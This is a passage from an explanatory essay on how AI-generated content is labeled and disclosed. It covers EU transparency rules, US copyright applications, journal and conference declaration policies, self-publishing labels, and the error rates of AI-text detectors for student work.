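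This definition avoids the problem with percentages because it depends on whether content could deceive people, not on how much of it AI changed. The Commission considers the content as a whole, including where it will appear and what its audience expects. It doesn't matter whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone.

Removing a passerby from the background of a photo usually doesn't create a deep fake, but substantially editing the background of a news photo with AI might. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated landscape if it doesn't mislead customers about the car. If AI makes the product look better than it is, the advertisement needs a label.

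The label has to be clear the first time someone sees the content. The Commission's guidelines rule out information "hidden under layers of menu options", which roughly describes Instagram's notice for AI-edited pictures, so an advertiser who posted a deep fake there couldn't rely on that notice. The duty to label falls on the advertiser because platforms that only distribute other people's content aren't deployers.

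For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, a less intrusive notice is enough. The Code allows the notice to appear in a film's opening or closing credits, or on a gallery's leaflet or entrance ticket.

Article 50 wouldn't have covered the edited video of President Biden that led to Meta's label, because nobody used AI to make it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to misleading media made with or without AI. It lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks. This approach is closer than Article 50 to what Meta's Oversight Board had asked for.

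### When AI-written text needs no label

The rule for text exempts deployers from labeling a text, even one written entirely by AI, if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, running the text through another AI system or approving it after a quick glance isn't enough. The publisher must also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

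| What happens to an article about a town council | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| AI writes it, and an editor checks the facts and approves it | No |
| AI writes it, another AI edits it, and a person corrects the grammar | Yes |
| A reporter writes it, and the website adds an AI summary that nobody reviews | Yes, for the summary |
| An editor approves it, and AI then rewrites it to make it shorter | Yes |
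| An editor approves it, and AI then corrects a comma | Probably not |

The fourth case needs a label because the editor approved a different text. Any substantive AI change after approval cancels the exemption, since the AI could have introduced a mistake that nobody checked. The publisher could presumably restore the exemption by having an editor review the new version.

The labeling rule treats translation differently from the marking rule. The Commission's examples of exempt text include an AI translation that a person has reviewed, which implies that an unreviewed one could need a label. So a translation tool might not have to mark its output, while a news site that published the same translation unreviewed would have to label it.

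This exemption relies on somebody taking responsibility for the text, much as the Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line does. It also resembles Paul Gigot's defense of the Druckenmiller op-ed. If an editor had properly reviewed such an article and the newspaper took responsibility for it, EU law wouldn't require a label, even if AI had supplied all the wording and ideas.

The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to protect readers from errors that nobody has checked for. It doesn't help readers who want to know who wrote the text, because a missing label isn't evidence of human writing. A careful reporter who used AI for one unreviewed paragraph would need a label, even though a website that checked its facts could publish text written entirely by AI without one.

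Abuse would also be hard to detect. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names the responsible person and describes the review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document the review of individual articles. An auditor could confirm that a website has a policy and an editor, but might find no evidence that the editor read a particular article.

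The labeling rule doesn't cover most other AI-written text, such as fantasy novels and most product descriptions, because that text doesn't inform the public about matters of public interest. The AI provider still has to mark the text, but the novelist or shop doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it.

### "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED"

Deployers can use three free EU icons. "AI GENERATED" is for deep fakes and public-interest texts that AI made entirely, and "AI MODIFIED" is for those that AI changed in part. A third icon has only the letters "AI", and deployers can add their own wording or a link to more information. PayTechLaw points out that the icons help only with the visible labels that deployers must show, so they don't replace the provider's marks.

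The two worded icons make a distinction that Instagram's "Made with AI" label didn't. In user tests in several EU countries, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and more noticeable than those without one. The Code also encourages deployers to explain what AI changed, such as a face.

Some works fit neither the "AI GENERATED" nor the "AI MODIFIED" icon well. Sekwenz, who studied the March 2026 draft of the Code, describes the first as meant for content with no human-made elements or editorial control beyond the prompt, and the second as meant for existing human work that AI partly altered. An artist who generates a realistic street scene and then paints several figures into it by hand has modified AI content. The plain "AI" icon with a sentence of explanation would be more accurate for that image.

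### Unclear thresholds and rarely reported labels

Sekwenz argues that European law left open when content is AI-generated enough to need a label, and gives beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline cases. The Commission's final guidelines now settle most of these cases. They exclude short image captions, treat many extended backgrounds as minor edits, and require a mark for face swaps. Beauty filters are still uncertain, because "cosmetic adjustments" usually don't create a deep fake but "substantial facial modification" requires a mark, and a filter that slims a face could count as either.

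Sekwenz also examined what platforms report when they restrict content. Under the Digital Services Act, they have to submit a statement of reasons for each such decision to a public database. Between September 2023 and April 2026, it received about 153 million statements about content classed as synthetic media:

| Reported measure | Statements | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 129.79 million | 84.8% |
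| Reduced visibility in feeds or rankings | 19.08 million | 12.5% |
| Labeling | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 million | 0.8% |

Platforms thus reported removing synthetic media about 91 times as often as labeling it. But Facebook and Instagram submitted almost 98 percent of the statements, so the figures mainly reflect how Meta moderates and reports. A statement about synthetic media also doesn't show that the platform acted because the content was synthetic. For example, Meta could have removed an AI-generated picture because it was a scam.

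As Sekwenz acknowledges, the database can't show how often platforms label AI content overall. It records 1.42 million labels over two and a half years, whereas Instagram displayed a trillion "AI info" labels in about a month. That gap is hard to explain even though the database covers only the EU. Platforms probably don't report most routine labels, perhaps because they don't regard them as restrictions. The figures are therefore better evidence of how platforms restrict synthetic media than of how rarely they label it.

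### What US copyright applicants disclose

Copyright protects only human authorship, so the US Copyright Office needs to know which parts of a work a person created. Under its March 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose any AI-generated material in the submitted work that is more than trivial, briefly describe what the human author contributed, and exclude the AI-generated material from their claim. They shouldn't list the AI system as an author.

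This is an output rule. If a novelist asked a chatbot for a chapter, deleted it and wrote a new one alone, the finished novel would contain nothing to exclude. In the Git AI example, the developer would have had to disclose the 40 AI-written lines in the first version of the 100-line program file, assuming they were creative enough to matter, but not after a colleague had replaced them all.

In a 2023 webinar, the US Copyright Office explained that applicants deciding whether to disclose AI material should ask whether it would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. The test doesn't depend on the percentage of the work that is AI-generated, so a single AI-written poem in a 900-page novel could require disclosure, while thousands of AI spelling corrections wouldn't.

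Applicants also don't have to disclose ideas that came from AI. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, whoever had them, so an author can take a general plot from a chatbot and claim copyright in all the text they write from it. A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase of an AI draft is harder to judge, because its detailed structure and sequence may still come from the AI.

### Prompts, edits and AI assistance

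In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control to make them authors of the result. Its example was a detailed request for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The AI system determined the cat's breed, coloring and pose, and added a human hand that the prompt hadn't requested. The Office compared repeated prompting to rerolling dice, because the user picks from the results without controlling how the system makes them.

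Jason Allen had tested this view with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won an art prize in 2022. Allen reported using at least 624 prompts and revisions in the image generator Midjourney, and then edited the result. The Office refused registration in 2023 because Allen wouldn't exclude the Midjourney material. Allen sued in 2024, arguing that extensive prompting is authorship. That argument has some force, since photographers can also get copyright for choosing among many shots. But a photographer usually controls the framing and the moment of exposure, while Allen's prompts left many comparable choices to Midjourney.

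People can still claim what they add. An artist who feeds a drawing into an AI system can claim the parts of it that remain recognizable in the result. People can also claim creative changes to AI output, or a creative selection and arrangement of it. In January 2025, the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. The head of the software company Invoke had made the image by repeatedly choosing areas of a picture and replacing them with AI-generated elements. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the elements, but not the elements themselves.

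Invoke had recorded the making of the picture in a time-lapse video. Even under a rule that covers only what remains in the finished work, a record of the process can be useful, because the picture doesn't show who arranged it.

The Office also distinguishes AI that assists an author from AI that replaces one. Using a tool to correct, sharpen or otherwise refine a person's own work doesn't cost that person the copyright. This is similar to the EU's exception for standard editing, but the purpose is different, and so are many of the results:

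| Work | EU transparency rules | US copyright application |
|---|---|---|
| An essay whose grammar AI corrected | No mark or label | Nothing to disclose |
| A news article that AI wrote and an editor fact-checked | A mark, but no visible label | Disclose the AI text |
| A fantasy novel with one AI-written chapter | A mark on the chapter, but no visible label | Disclose the chapter |
| A program with a substantial AI-written module | No mark or label | Disclose the module |

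The news article doesn't need an EU label if a human reviews it, but checking its facts doesn't make the editor its author. If the editor changed nothing, there would be no human-written text to register.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to be registered for copyright. It ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling didn't decide how much a person has to contribute when using AI, which is the question that matters to most applicants.

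Applicants have a reason to understate AI's role, since disclosing it narrows what they own. The Office generally relies on what they write and has no dependable way to check it. It registered the whole of Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, then learned from social media posts that Kashtanova had used Midjourney for it. In February 2023, the Office replaced the registration with one that covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images.

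A false statement in a copyright application can cause trouble if the author later sues someone for copying. The defendant can look for evidence of undisclosed AI use, such as chat logs or old drafts. The court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse registration. Authors who make an honest mistake can file a correction, but they need to remember or have a record of which parts came from AI.

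## AI declarations in scholarly journals and book publishing

Journals, like the US Copyright Office, mostly rely on what authors tell them about their AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that in January 2025, 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use, and by October nearly 800 more did. Yet very few published papers contain a disclosure. Some authors have broken the rules, but others used AI only in ways their journal exempts.

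### What authors have to declare

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should ask whether authors used AI "in the production of submitted work", and authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of a section added in January 2026, extends this to "any stage" of the process, including editing, and asks authors to name the tool and its purpose. The rule applies to how the work was made and sets no minimum amount of AI use, so read literally it covers even using AI to correct a comma.

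Large publishers usually exempt light editing from AI declarations. Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare AI-assisted copy-editing, according to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*. Elsevier asks for a separate statement before the reference list about AI use in preparing the manuscript, but exempts basic grammar and spelling checks. AI use in the research itself belongs in the methods section.

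In its 2026 rule, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, every paper must have a section on AI use, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose 12 kinds of help, such as translating, proposing hypotheses, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for other common tasks, including editing text and finding literature.

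Under these rules, authors should describe how they used AI but need not provide prompts or chat logs. A few journals want more detail. Under the medical journal PJOHNS's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, authors who used a chatbot to do analysis or write code should provide the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version. An editor could then repeat the request, though the chatbot may give a different answer.

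### One paper under four rules

Suppose a researcher writes a paper on night shifts and blood pressure. She uses a chatbot to search the literature, draft one paragraph of the introduction, correct her grammar and write the code for her statistical analysis. She later rewrites the paragraph completely.

| AI use | ICMJE | Springer Nature | Elsevier | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Declare | Probably declare | Probably declare | Recommended |
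| Drafting a paragraph that she later rewrites | Declare | Probably declare | Probably declare | Recommended |
| Correcting grammar | Declare | Exempt | Exempt | Recommended |
| Writing the analysis code | Declare | Declare | Declare | Required or recommended |

ICLR's policy is unclear on whether she must declare the use of AI for her code, because the code falls under both "implement methods", which is on the required list, and "create or edit software code", which is on the recommended one.

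The rewritten paragraph is the only item that a process label would include and an output label would leave out, and none of these rules clearly addresses it. An author who guesses wrong could easily make a false disclosure. Of 65 top computer science conferences, 21 link to, mention or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM offers a sample sentence stating that ChatGPT "was utilized to generate sections of this Work". If the researcher copied it, readers would look for AI-written sections that no longer exist. The ACM also advises authors to disclose when they are unsure, which makes this mistake more likely.

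She could avoid the problem with one sentence: "A chatbot helped us find papers, drafted a paragraph that we replaced, corrected our grammar and wrote the analysis code, which we tested on simulated data." A reviewer would then know to check the code and ignore the rest.

### How many authors declare AI use

Declaration rates differ enormously depending on where researchers look:

| Papers | Share that declared AI use |
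|---|---|
| 75,172 papers published since 2023, mostly in journals with AI policies | 0.1% |
| 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network medical journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group medical journals | 5.7% |
| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference | 40% |
| 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The lowest figure comes from He and Bu, who searched the full text of papers for statements about AI help with writing and found 76. To estimate actual use, they treated the adjectives in a group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing:

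*P*(*w*) = (1 − *α*) *P*_human(*w*) + *α* *P*_AI(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is how often the word *w* appears, and *α* is the AI share that best explains the observed words. He and Bu conclude that in early 2025, only about one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 with statistical signs of it. Since 0.43 percent of papers declared AI use, that ratio puts *α* at roughly 17 percent.

That ratio is less exact than it seems, because *α* describes a group of texts as a whole. The same value could come from a few abstracts that AI wrote entirely or from many that it lightly edited. If it lightly edited many, more than 40 papers would have used AI for each one that declared it, but more of them might also have been exempt from declaring it.

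The search could also have missed declarations, because He and Bu report those in the methods and acknowledgments, while some journals want them in a separate section, the cover letter or the submission form. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that 4.1 percent of submissions to *JAMA Network Open* declared AI use when the form asked. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in the same journal and found only 15, or 0.2 percent, that disclosed AI help with writing. Their sample began before ChatGPT existed and they excluded uses such as coding, but a twentyfold difference suggests that many declarations never reach readers.

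Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a commercial detector on the articles. It flagged 195 as containing AI text, and only six of those had a disclosure. Some of the 195 were probably mistakes, since the detector flagged as many as 2.2 percent of a month's articles even before AI writing tools were popular. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would account for about 73 of them. But false positives can't explain the rise in the share of articles flagged, which reached 11.3 percent by March 2025.

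The conference figures show that authors will declare AI use when a venue makes it routine, but a routine declaration can mean little. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common contained the same three-paragraph statement, word for word. According to the statement, AI played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. That may be true of all 95 papers, but their authors evidently didn't write it to describe their own work.

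AI policies don't clearly increase disclosure. He and Bu found that two thirds of the papers disclosing AI use were in journals with an AI policy. About 70 percent of journals had one, so papers in those journals were about as likely to disclose as papers elsewhere, if both kinds of journal published similar numbers of papers per journal. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) notes that the analysis doesn't establish that policies caused the increase.

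### Exempt uses and omitted disclosures

No study has directly measured how much of the gap consists of exempt uses. The best figures for a rough estimate come from the 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports that an AI detector flagged 2,749 (23 percent) of the 11,959 abstracts from manuscripts submitted to these journals in 2024. False positives would explain only about 26 of these, since the detector flagged 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT.

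Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, even though AACR requires disclosure. In the first half of 2025, an AI text detector flagged 36 percent of abstracts, but only 9 percent of submissions declared AI use.

But the detector couldn't distinguish AI-written text from text that AI had translated or edited, and AACR treats these differently. Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* quotes AACR's rule that authors must describe in detail any use of AI to produce new text, "unlike in the limited case" of revising or translating their own. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), which cover meeting abstracts, also single out new text.

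Of every 100 AACR manuscripts, 36 contain AI text and 9 of those declare it, which leaves 27 undeclared. If revising and translating needed no declaration, some of those 27 might be exempt. The exempt share is unknown, but *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the AI uses declared to JAMA Network journals were for correcting or refining language. If the same share applied to AACR manuscripts, declared or not, about 18 of the 27 would be exempt and 9 would be omitted disclosures.

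On those assumptions, two thirds of the gap comes from manuscripts that needed no declaration, but three quarters of the authors who should have declared AI use didn't. These figures depend heavily on which authors declare. Between 11 and 12 of the 36 manuscripts would need a declaration. Only two or three required declarations would be missing if all nine declarations came from these manuscripts, but all of them would be missing if the nine came from authors who had only polished their text.

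Exemptions explain much less of the low declaration rate at JAMA Network, whose form asks about editing as well as writing. Only 4.2 percent of submissions there declared AI use in May 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.7 percent of submissions to the BMJ Group declared AI use, and compares this with surveys in which 28 to 76 percent of researchers reported using it. The comparison exaggerates the gap if the surveys count people who use AI for only some of their papers, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

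### Why authors don't mention AI

Authors may disagree with journals about which uses of AI to disclose. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, a repost of the researchers' reply to a letter about their JAMA Network findings, suggests that authors have "differing views" on this. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) reports that editors of those journals also see a lack of clarity about when and how to disclose AI use.

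Mohapatra and Pruthi measured this disagreement by asking 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96 and identifying literature 2.46. Ratings were about half a point higher when AI did most of the work and the author checked it only loosely. The participants were volunteers, so they may have held stronger opinions than most researchers.

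Authors mostly declare the uses of AI that these researchers cared about least. Among ICLR's 2026 disclosures, 96.5 percent mentioned editing and only 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. This must be partly because more people use AI for editing, but editing is also the safest use to admit. An author who mentions only editing can appear open while leaving out AI's role in the analysis.

Authors also forget some uses. The blood pressure researcher might search the literature in January and submit in November, and in the AI memory experiment, people confused sources after only a week. With several authors, the one who fills in the form may not know what the others did.

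He and Bu suggest that authors also fear closer scrutiny, biased reviews and damage to their reputations. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing AI translation may reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, and they recommend hiding such disclosures during review.

### Do reviewers penalize a declaration?

The closest test of that fear is *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), which took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI models reviewed the versions, producing 23,652 reviews with scores from 0 to 10.

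| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing, wrote code or helped with the research | Between −0.07 and +0.13, none statistically significant |
| Planned and ran the experiments as an agent, with authors reviewing each step | Significant drops from three of the six reviewers, such as −0.48 from Gemini 4 Argon asked only for a rating |
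| Did all the work | Drops from all six, from −0.22 to −4.12 |

These reviewers would therefore be unlikely to mark down the blood pressure researcher, but they might mark down an author who disclosed that an agent ran the experiments. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepted the best 27.4 percent of papers. For the reviewers that significantly lowered their ratings, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher when an honest statement about an agent was added than when the papers were simply reviewed a second time.

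This gives authors a reason to understate AI's role when readers would most want to know about it. However, the statement about agents was blunter than most real ones, and Leysen and colleagues tested only one wording for each level of AI use. They know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

The evidence about human editors covers how they treat manuscripts containing AI text, not how they respond to declarations of AI use. Evanko and Di Natale found that AACR journals were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if AI text was detected in it. The AI text may not have caused the rejections, because weaker manuscripts might also contain more of it.

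Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect the statement without showing it to AI reviewers. That would protect honest authors, but a reviewer who didn't know that AI wrote the analysis code would have less reason to examine it closely.

They also read the AI statements in 160 of the ICLR submissions, and not one reported using no AI, so a bare "AI used" label couldn't have told these papers apart. The levels are more informative: 61 statements described help with the text at most, 37 added code, 37 added input on the research itself, and 24 described AI doing research largely on its own. (The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method.)

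### STOC's video requirement

The 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors, reviewers and committee members to use AI. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, the organizers' main worry is that authors can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work.

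In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20-to-30-minute video on the problem, the results and the ideas behind the proofs, with the author visible. Authors can prepare the slides with AI but have to give the talk themselves. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI but exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the clarity of their own text. The explanation of the policies also suggests including an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if the authors used no AI.

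A video can show that an author understands the work, but it is neither a process label nor an output label, since the author could understand a proof that AI found entirely on its own. Like the Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line, a video works without an honest declaration of AI use, but it also requires the author to explain the work. For the blood pressure paper, a talk about why the code adjusts for age would help a reviewer more than the sentence "AI was used for coding".

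The requirement has weaknesses. An author could memorize an explanation that a chatbot wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand nothing. The videos also take time to watch. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and at 25 minutes each the videos would last almost 700 hours. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there are no results yet.

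### Two definitions of an AI-written book

Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, requires authors to declare AI-generated text, which Amazon defines as text created by an AI tool, even if the author later edited it substantially. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted text, which they wrote themselves and only refined with AI.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, offers a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books. The mark certifies that a person wrote the finished text, but authors may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling.

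Suppose a novelist has a chatbot draft a chapter, then spends two months rewriting it until only a few short phrases from the draft remain. Amazon's definition still covers the chapter, but the book could qualify for the Guild's mark, because almost all of the finished wording is the novelist's. The results can also be the other way around:

| Manuscript | Amazon | "Human Authored" mark |
|---|---|---|
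| AI drafts a chapter, and the novelist rewrites nearly every sentence | AI-generated, so declare it | Could qualify |
| The novelist writes the whole book, and AI rewords most sentences | AI-assisted, so no declaration | Probably wouldn't qualify |
| The novelist writes the whole book, and AI corrects the spelling | AI-assisted, so no declaration | Qualifies |

Amazon's rule depends partly on what remains in the finished book, so a novelist who deleted the only AI-generated chapter would have nothing to declare. The Authors Guild also considers what remains, but it counts AI content differently. Amazon looks at who wrote the first draft of a passage, while the Guild looks at who wrote the final words. Amazon's definition would tell readers more about whose story it is, and the Guild's would tell them more about who wrote the prose.

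For both Amazon's distinction and the Guild's, the evidence is mainly the author's word. Amazon's is especially hard to check because a finished chapter doesn't show who wrote its first draft. The Guild's is a little easier to check because an AI detector can at least examine the final wording.

Amazon collects the declaration for its own use, so shoppers don't see it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels in which none of the books with substantial detected AI text had a disclosure visible to buyers. Some of their authors may have told Amazon.

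When a book has no label, some buyers guess whether AI wrote it. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 percent accused the book of being AI-written. The figure was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, and an author who had written every word could do little to disprove the accusation.

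## Student writing: recorded drafting against detection of the final text

A false accusation of using AI can do more harm to a student, who may lose a degree, than to an author, who may lose some sales. Schools can check how a student wrote an essay by running a detector on the submitted text or by looking at a drafting record, which shows what the student typed, pasted and deleted, when, and sometimes what an AI tool supplied. Detectors test for AI content that remains in the essay, which an output label would cover, while drafting records provide some of the history needed for a process label.

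### How detectors score an essay

Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the words of a text are according to a language model. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. A teacher usually sees only a label or a figure such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that such a figure could be a share of sentences or a rescaled score, and isn't necessarily the probability that AI wrote the essay.

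People can also write predictable prose, especially in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so adding AI wording made them look more human to the detectors.

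People, including Goldbach in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), still cite that result against detectors, but it describes software from 2023. Schnell cites a 2024 study in which detectors built specifically for graduate admissions test essays almost perfectly separated human essays from ChatGPT's and showed no bias against non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

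### Recent error rates

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) provide much more data on non-native writers in *Style as a Confound*. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts from an editing service, each in its original form and as edited by a native speaker. To measure false positives, they ran 13 openly available detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written. Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals, MAGE flagged 16.7 percent, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2 percent and Log-rank all of them.

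A detector that flags every manuscript provides no evidence about any of them, and its default threshold is probably wrong for academic prose. Human editing led Fast-DetectGPT to flag more manuscripts and MAGE to flag fewer. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and had no native writers for comparison, so the study can't show how biased a school's detector is. It does show that AI detectors vary too much for one error rate to describe them all.

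Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers. They had Google's Gemini reword each abstract, and separately had it write a new one from the article. This is how many the detectors flagged:

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, as published | 0% | 0% |
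| 2013–15, reworded by AI | 64% | 38% |
| 2013–15, written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| 2023–25, as published | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–25, reworded by AI | 80% | 49% |
| 2023–25, written by AI from the article | 97% | 85% |

The top row shows an excellent result for the detectors, with no errors in 306 abstracts, although the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. The flags on recent published abstracts may be correct, since nobody knows which of those authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts but only 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts. Theologians might use AI more, or their style might resemble AI's, since long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores.

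The results for reworded abstracts matter most for students whose school allows AI editing. But Gemini was told to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which goes further than correcting grammar, and it was editing published abstracts rather than student essays.

Smaller edits can also trigger a flag. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers asked a small language model to make "extremely minor" edits to human texts. ZeroGPT then flagged 32 percent of the texts, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. These were older versions of the detectors, but Rajendhran and colleagues' results with Pangram 4 suggest that the problem remains.

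The error rate also depends on how a school reads the result. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors labeled few of these essays "AI", but counting "mixed" as AI use made the false-positive rate much higher. For GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident results.

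### A base-rate calculation

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Washington State University canceled its detection contract in February 2026. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the university estimated that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,500.

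To find out how often a flag is correct, a school also needs to know how many assignments AI wrote. If *p* is that share, *s* is the share of AI-written assignments that the detector flags, and *f* is its false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose there are exactly 150,000 assignments, the detector flags 80 percent of the AI-written ones, and *f* is 1 percent:

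| Share written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 1,485 | 45% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 1,350 | 90% |
| 30% | 36,000 | 1,050 | 97% |

The same flag could therefore be wrong more often than right in one class and fairly strong evidence in another. Even in the middle row, one in ten flagged assignments is wrongly flagged, a high error rate for a process that can end in expulsion.

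A student's risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. With a 1 percent error rate and independent errors, a student who submitted 40 honest essays would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style changes little between essays. A few students might therefore get several false flags while most get none, and a teacher could easily mistake the repeated flags for independent confirmation.

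### Polished by AI or drafted by AI

Suppose a student writes, "The treaty failed because nobody paid to enforce it," and an AI tool changes this to "The treaty failed because no signatory funded its enforcement." A second student asks a chatbot why the treaty failed. It replies, "The treaty ultimately failed because no signatory funded its enforcement," and the student deletes "ultimately". The final sentences are identical, so a detector cannot distinguish them, although only the first student worked out the reason.

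Whole essays will rarely match word for word, but the two ways of writing can still produce very similar texts. Schnell uses a standard result from statistics to show the limit this places on any detector. If two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible average error is:

*R* = ½ (1 − TV)

TV, or total variation, measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If polished human essays and lightly edited AI essays had a TV of 0.4, even the best possible detector would be wrong 30 percent of the time, because the text wouldn't contain enough information to do better. A longer essay may contain more clues.

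The figures from Karr and colleagues suggest that a flag does little to show whether AI wrote a text or only reworded it. Among the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 97 percent of those that AI wrote and 64 percent of those that it reworded. If a teacher initially thought the two equally likely, a Pangram flag would raise the probability that AI wrote the text from 50 percent to only 60 percent, and a GPTZero flag would raise it to 69 percent. The teacher would have good evidence that a model had affected the wording, but little evidence of whose work it was.

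Newer detectors are designed to measure how much AI edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) notes that several now have a category for mixed writing but still assess the text as a whole, and proposes locating AI edits word by word. That could help enforce an output rule based on wording. In the treaty example, though, even a perfect tool of this kind would mark nearly the same words in both essays.

Conversely, human editing can hide AI writing from a detector. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited AI-written abstracts. Pangram, an AI detector, no longer classed the text as AI in 18 percent of cases when the editors hadn't been told the source and in 23 percent when they had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The more characters the editors changed, the more likely an abstract was to pass as human.

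GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for Schnell's own paper and wrote portions of early drafts, Schnell rewrote most sections, and another model then edited some of the language. Readers know this only because Schnell describes it in the paper, since no detection score could show it.

### What a drafting record contains

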